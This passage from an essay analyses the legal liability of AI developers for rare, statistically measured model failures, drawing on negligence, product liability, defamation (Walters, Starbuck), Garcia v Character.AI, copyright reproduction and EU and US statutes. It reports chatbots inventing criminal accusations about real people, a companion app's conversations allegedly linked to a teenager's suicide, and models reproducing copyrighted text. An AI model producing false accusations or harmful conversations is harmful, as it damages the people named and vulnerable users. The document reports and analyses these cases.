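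A failure that a developer has measured at once in 10,000 outputs is foreseeable in this sense. At 100 million outputs a day, the developer should expect about 10,000 failures daily. It still has to be shown that the developer was careless, and US courts sometimes explain carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is required if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm.

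Suppose one failure in 1,000 leads to an injury that costs $50,000. The 10,000 daily failures then cause ten injuries and $500,000 of harm, and a filter that catches 95% of the failures would prevent $475,000 of that harm. If the filter costs $100,000 a day, including the nuisance of wrongly blocked answers, a developer that leaves it out looks negligent. But if each failure only wastes a cent's worth of a user's time, the daily harm is $100, and the developer has no duty to buy the filter even though the failure rate is the same.

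The developer may also know more than the average rate shows. One failure in 10,000 outputs might mean that every prompt carries the same small risk, or that one prompt in 10,000 fails every time. In the second case, a developer that has found the prompt can predict the harmful answer almost exactly. Similarly, if a failure is rare overall but common in conversations about self-harm, the developer can foresee that it will affect the people it is most likely to hurt.

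In product liability cases, courts examine the product instead of the developer's conduct. US law broadly recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect if the maker left out a warning that would have reduced such a risk.

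A manufacturer is liable for a cracked bottle even if it took all possible care and only one bottle in 10,000 was cracked. It is doubtful that a harmful output is comparable, although it too is a rare bad item from a process that mostly produces good ones. The cracked bottle differs from its design, whereas the harmful answer comes from the same parameters and the same random sampling as the good answers, all working as intended. A plaintiff would therefore probably have to argue that the design was defective and point to an alternative, such as a filter, different training or a lower temperature. Repeated trials are well suited to testing that argument, because a tester can run both designs and compare their failure rates.

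### Does liability punish developers for measuring?

A developer that measures a failure rate creates a document that a plaintiff can use against it. A rival that never runs the test can say it didn't know. Liability for known failure rates could therefore discourage developers from measuring them, even though the failures would continue.

Negligence law partly answers this question, because a developer can be liable for failures it should reasonably have known about. For short answers, the 30,000 trials needed to find a one-in-10,000 failure cost only a few dollars at Broadwater's prices, so a company that skipped them could not easily justify missing the failure. Missing a failure in an agent is easier to justify, because agents cost far more to test.

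Strict liability (liability without fault) reduces the problem further. If a developer has to pay for the harm whether or not it knew the rate, it gains nothing by staying ignorant, and measuring the rate may help it find a cheap way to reduce what it pays. The objection is most serious where liability depends on what the defendant actually knew, as it does in US defamation law when the plaintiff is a public figure.

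Legislators can also require developers to test their models and disclose the results, so that a company gains no legal advantage over its rivals by avoiding tests. This works only if the required test could have found the failure. A test of 50 trials has a 0.5% chance of detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, so a developer could comply with a vague duty to test and learn almost nothing about such failures.

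### A false accusation that nobody believed

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that several attempts failed before ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on 19 May 2025.

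She gave three independent reasons, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes at length. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since Riehl had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

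Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes produce falsehoods. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake however much care it took. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut him.

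Under the ruling, a developer is not liable merely because it knew that a model can err. A plaintiff might still show that the developer had measured a high rate of made-up answers to one kind of request, and that a known and affordable change would have reduced it. Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry practice, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard a court would judge it by.

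As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. If 1% of ChatGPT's answers contain a false accusation, the next answer probably doesn't, so a general error rate will almost never meet this standard.

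The result could change with a narrower group of prompts. Riehl was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. Suppose a developer had sent the model 200 requests to summarise documents it could not have seen, and found that 150 of the answers were invented. The developer would then know that such an answer is probably false, though it could not know what accusations the answer would contain. No court seems to have considered this kind of evidence. The plaintiff would also have to show that the people responsible for the output knew about the test result.

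Riehl's repeated attempts also matter, because retrying raises the chance of getting an invented summary. If a model invents a summary in 10% of trials and otherwise gives none, a user who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting an invented one. People tend to stop when they get something that looks like an answer, so the invented summary can be the one they keep. A developer that measures only first attempts would underestimate how often its users see this failure.

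Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI made a broader argument earlier in the case, suggesting that outputs can never count as statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". This seems wrong as a general rule. A reader sees only the finished sentence, not the probabilities behind it, and that sentence can do the same damage whether a person chose each word or a program drew them at random. Cason's decision rested on the warnings and on what this particular reader knew.

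### When the developer has been told

A more recent case depends on whether the company had notice of its chatbot's false outputs. The activist Robby Starbuck complained to Google on X in December 2023 and February 2024 that its chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him. He says he also wrote to the company's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs between 14 August and 17 October 2025, most of which accuse him of crimes or sexual misconduct. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

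Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. She distinguished it from *Walters*, which the Georgia court had decided after the parties exchanged evidence. Starbuck alleged that he had warned Google before the outputs appeared, and accused the company of deliberately building its model to defame him. Google's warnings to users might still defeat the claim, but Adams had no evidence of their wording or of who saw them.

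Adams did not find Google liable. At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. She had not seen the letters to the legal department, but she held it possible that they identified the same false statements, that they reached the people responsible for the model's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did not.

A warning changes what the developer can foresee. Before the warning, Google might have known only that its model sometimes makes up crimes about people. Afterwards it knew that the model had done this to a named person, and it could test for the problem by asking the model about him a few thousand times. By Starbuck's count, Google's models falsely said he was at the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol on four days in August 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*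 (2026) reports that he had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot made the same claim. A falsehood that recurs on different days and in different companies' models is unlikely to be an isolated accident of sampling.

In 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a rule under which a company that learns of a specific false statement would have to take reasonable steps to block it. Blocking one sentence is easier than blocking every rewording of it. Repeated sampling after the fix would show how often the false statement still appears.

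Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot's own output. Its responses to him supposedly included claims that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck can't argue that the model habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence against Google. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to rule out that the model could describe its own design accurately.

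*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this attempt to prove a company's state of mind from its chatbot's statements. The chatbot's confession seems very weak evidence. A model can produce a precise number without access to any record of it, and a leading question makes a confession more probable. A court could have someone ask the same version of the model the same questions a thousand times. If the number of users changed from run to run, it could not have come from a log. A stable answer would not prove the claim, since models can be consistently wrong, but Google's server records might show whether it is true.

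Sampling could be more useful for estimating how many people saw a falsehood. Tedone notes that this number is hard to establish because outputs vary between users, and that in England a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. If logs showed that 50,000 people had asked about someone, and the falsehood appeared in 2% of trials on similar prompts, around 1,000 people would probably have seen it. This works only if the expert can still run the model version those people used, with the same hidden instructions and web results.

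### Is a chatbot a product?

*Garcia* concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where chatbots play fictional characters. His mother sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, assuming for that ruling that the allegations were true. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app caused the death.

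The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or expressions as products, but have sometimes treated the software that delivers them as a product. She let product claims based on defects in the app continue and excluded those based on the ideas or expressions within it. The complaint listed several such defects: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had characters that imitated human mannerisms.

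Under this approach, the mother does not need to show that anyone could have predicted a particular message. Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She also found that the complaint described a foreseeable risk, partly because Google employees had warned about users reading too much into a similar model's words.

Design and expression may be hard to distinguish in other cases. An age check is a design choice separate from anything the model writes. Training a model to refuse a request is also a design choice, but it takes effect only through the model's words. A plaintiff who shows that different training would have cut the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 is complaining about both the model's design and its expression.

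### Is an output nobody chose anyone's speech?

The defendants in *Garcia* also relied on the First Amendment, which limits the power of US courts and legislatures to penalise speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" qualify.

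She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 social media case. If a company writes a program to remove posts that support a certain view, the program carries out the company's choice. Barrett asked whether the same is true if the company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and relies on it to determine which posts qualify.

Unpredictability is central to law professor Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that developers build models that can produce almost any text, and do not intend to communicate the particular text a model produces. In his view, an output that nobody intends to communicate is not protected speech, so governments have more freedom to regulate it for safety.

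Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They point to the rights of companies that create models, users who want to read the outputs, and users who write with a model's help. Readers have their rights even if nobody predicted the words. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1965, when it protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights.

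In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech organisation FIRE criticises Conway's order on similar grounds, saying it overlooked the expressive nature of language models and some of the people whose rights were at stake. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that Conway was wrong.

Salib is right that developers rarely choose a model's exact words, but they can still choose some properties of its outputs. A company that trains a model to refuse racist jokes, and checks in thousands of trials that it does, has made a choice about content much as an editor does. But nobody at the company decided whether an answer about Richard Feynman would say "Queens" or "New York City". The case for treating an output as the developer's expression therefore seems stronger for properties the developer deliberately made more likely than for those left to chance.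 Readers' rights could cover both, so this distinction has little bearing on them.

Developers could still be liable for an output that counts as speech. Defamation is speech, and courts hold people liable for it under rules designed to leave room for honest mistakes. The dispute over whether outputs are speech matters more for product liability and for safety laws that restrict what a model may write. A company that claims its model's answers as its own expression may also find it awkward to argue, in another case, that it is not responsible for them.

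### How many attempts does it take to copy an article?

Failing to predict an output is less of an excuse in copyright law. In the United States, someone who directly infringes a copyright can be liable without knowing or intending it. Courts may still need to know how readily a model reproduces a protected text, because this is relevant to whether the model stores the text, whether users receive copies and how much the owner loses.

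The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and included examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get them. The Times disputed this, saying it had simply prompted the model with the openings of its own articles.

If a prompt produces a given text with probability $q$ in each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent trials is

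$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

A long exact match is still evidence even if it took many attempts to find. Suppose a model that had never encountered an article could guess each next token with a probability of 50%, which is generous for most prose. It would reproduce a passage of 50 tokens about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, so the chance of a match in 10,000 attempts would be around one in 100 billion. A match therefore shows that the model learned the passage, unless the prompt supplied it or the passage is a stock phrase. It does not show that the developer copied the passage from the newspaper's website, since other pages may have quoted it.

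A high $n$ suggests that an ordinary user is unlikely to get the passage from a single attempt with those prompts. But the total can mislead if the attempts used many different prompts. If a lawyer tries 100 prompts 100 times each, and one of them reproduces the article every time, the success rate is 1% overall and 100% for that prompt. A single success is also poor evidence of the rate. One success in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A court needs every prompt, the number of attempts on each and all the failures to judge either side's account.

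Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate $q$ without counting attempts by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens, as Jones and colleagues did for sentences about dangerous substances. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues applied this method to books and open models. They found that for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of continuing a short extract with the exact next 50 tokens. A defendant could not explain a result like that by saying that someone had made many attempts.

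The dispute between publishers and OpenAI has since turned to outputs from real conversations. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September in the combined news cases, OpenAI asked for a ruling without a trial. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. The publishers, who filed their own motion the same day, counted 10.8 million articles that they say were taken.

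The publishers' figure measures what went into the models, while OpenAI's measures what came out. If the logs are a random sample, 24 cases is a rate of 1.2 reproductions per million chats, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. That rate is low, but a service with a billion chats a day would still produce about 1,200 reproductions in that time.

OpenAI's count is also compatible with the Times's examples. The logs give a behaviour rate, which depends on what users ask for, and few users paste in the opening of an article and ask for the rest. The Times's test is closer to measuring the elicitation probability of prompts designed to reveal copying. A filter that blocks long quotations would lower the behaviour rate without removing anything from the model.

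Counting only verbatim copies may also miss some infringements, because a grader that looks for identical strings would not find a close summary. In a related case brought by authors, Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that Judge Sidney Stein let a claim based on ChatGPT's outputs proceed after examining summaries of novels such as George R. R. Martin's.

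A measured rate could also matter if users are the ones who infringe. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) reports that Stein allowed a claim that OpenAI had contributed to its users' infringement. The standard he applied covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. The blog warned that the Supreme Court might reject this standard in *Cox v. Sony*, which was then pending. Where the standard applies, a publisher would have an obvious reason to ask for a developer's own count of reproductions.

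### What the law requires developers to test and disclose

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and imposes liability without requiring fault. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release, among other circumstances.

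The Directive also makes it harder for a company to benefit from secrecy. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim of injury plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product is defective if the company fails to comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions.

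Article 11 lets a developer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The test is objective, so the developer's own ignorance is not enough. If 30,000 inexpensive trials would have revealed a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a company that ran 50 could hardly call it undiscoverable. The company would have a better argument if the failure appeared only when a thousand agents shared messages and nobody had seen such a failure before.

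The Directive would not have helped Walters, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to reputation. Its recitals also say that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. It is unclear whether the same advice from a chatbot would count as information or as a fault in software.

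The EU's AI Act deals with testing before any harm occurs. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Under the code, evaluations should be reproducible and valid within the test setting, and their results should carry over to real use.

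California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

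These state laws focus on catastrophes. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm from a model that flatters users or invents accusations would normally fall below this threshold, even if the developer had measured the failure rate precisely.

Neither the EU texts nor the California and New York laws specify a number of trials or a level of statistical confidence. There is a reasonable case for not fixing a number, because the right one depends on how serious the failure is, how often people will use the model and what each trial costs. A minimum of 30,000 trials would be trivial for short answers and very expensive for long agent tasks. A developer could also meet this minimum by running all 30,000 trials on one harmless prompt.

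Lawmakers could instead require developers to publish the number of prompts, the number of trials on each, how they chose the prompts and how often the grader makes mistakes. A court could then work out which failures the test could have found. If a company reported no failures in 300 independent trials, for example, a judge could see that the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean a million failures in 100 million outputs.
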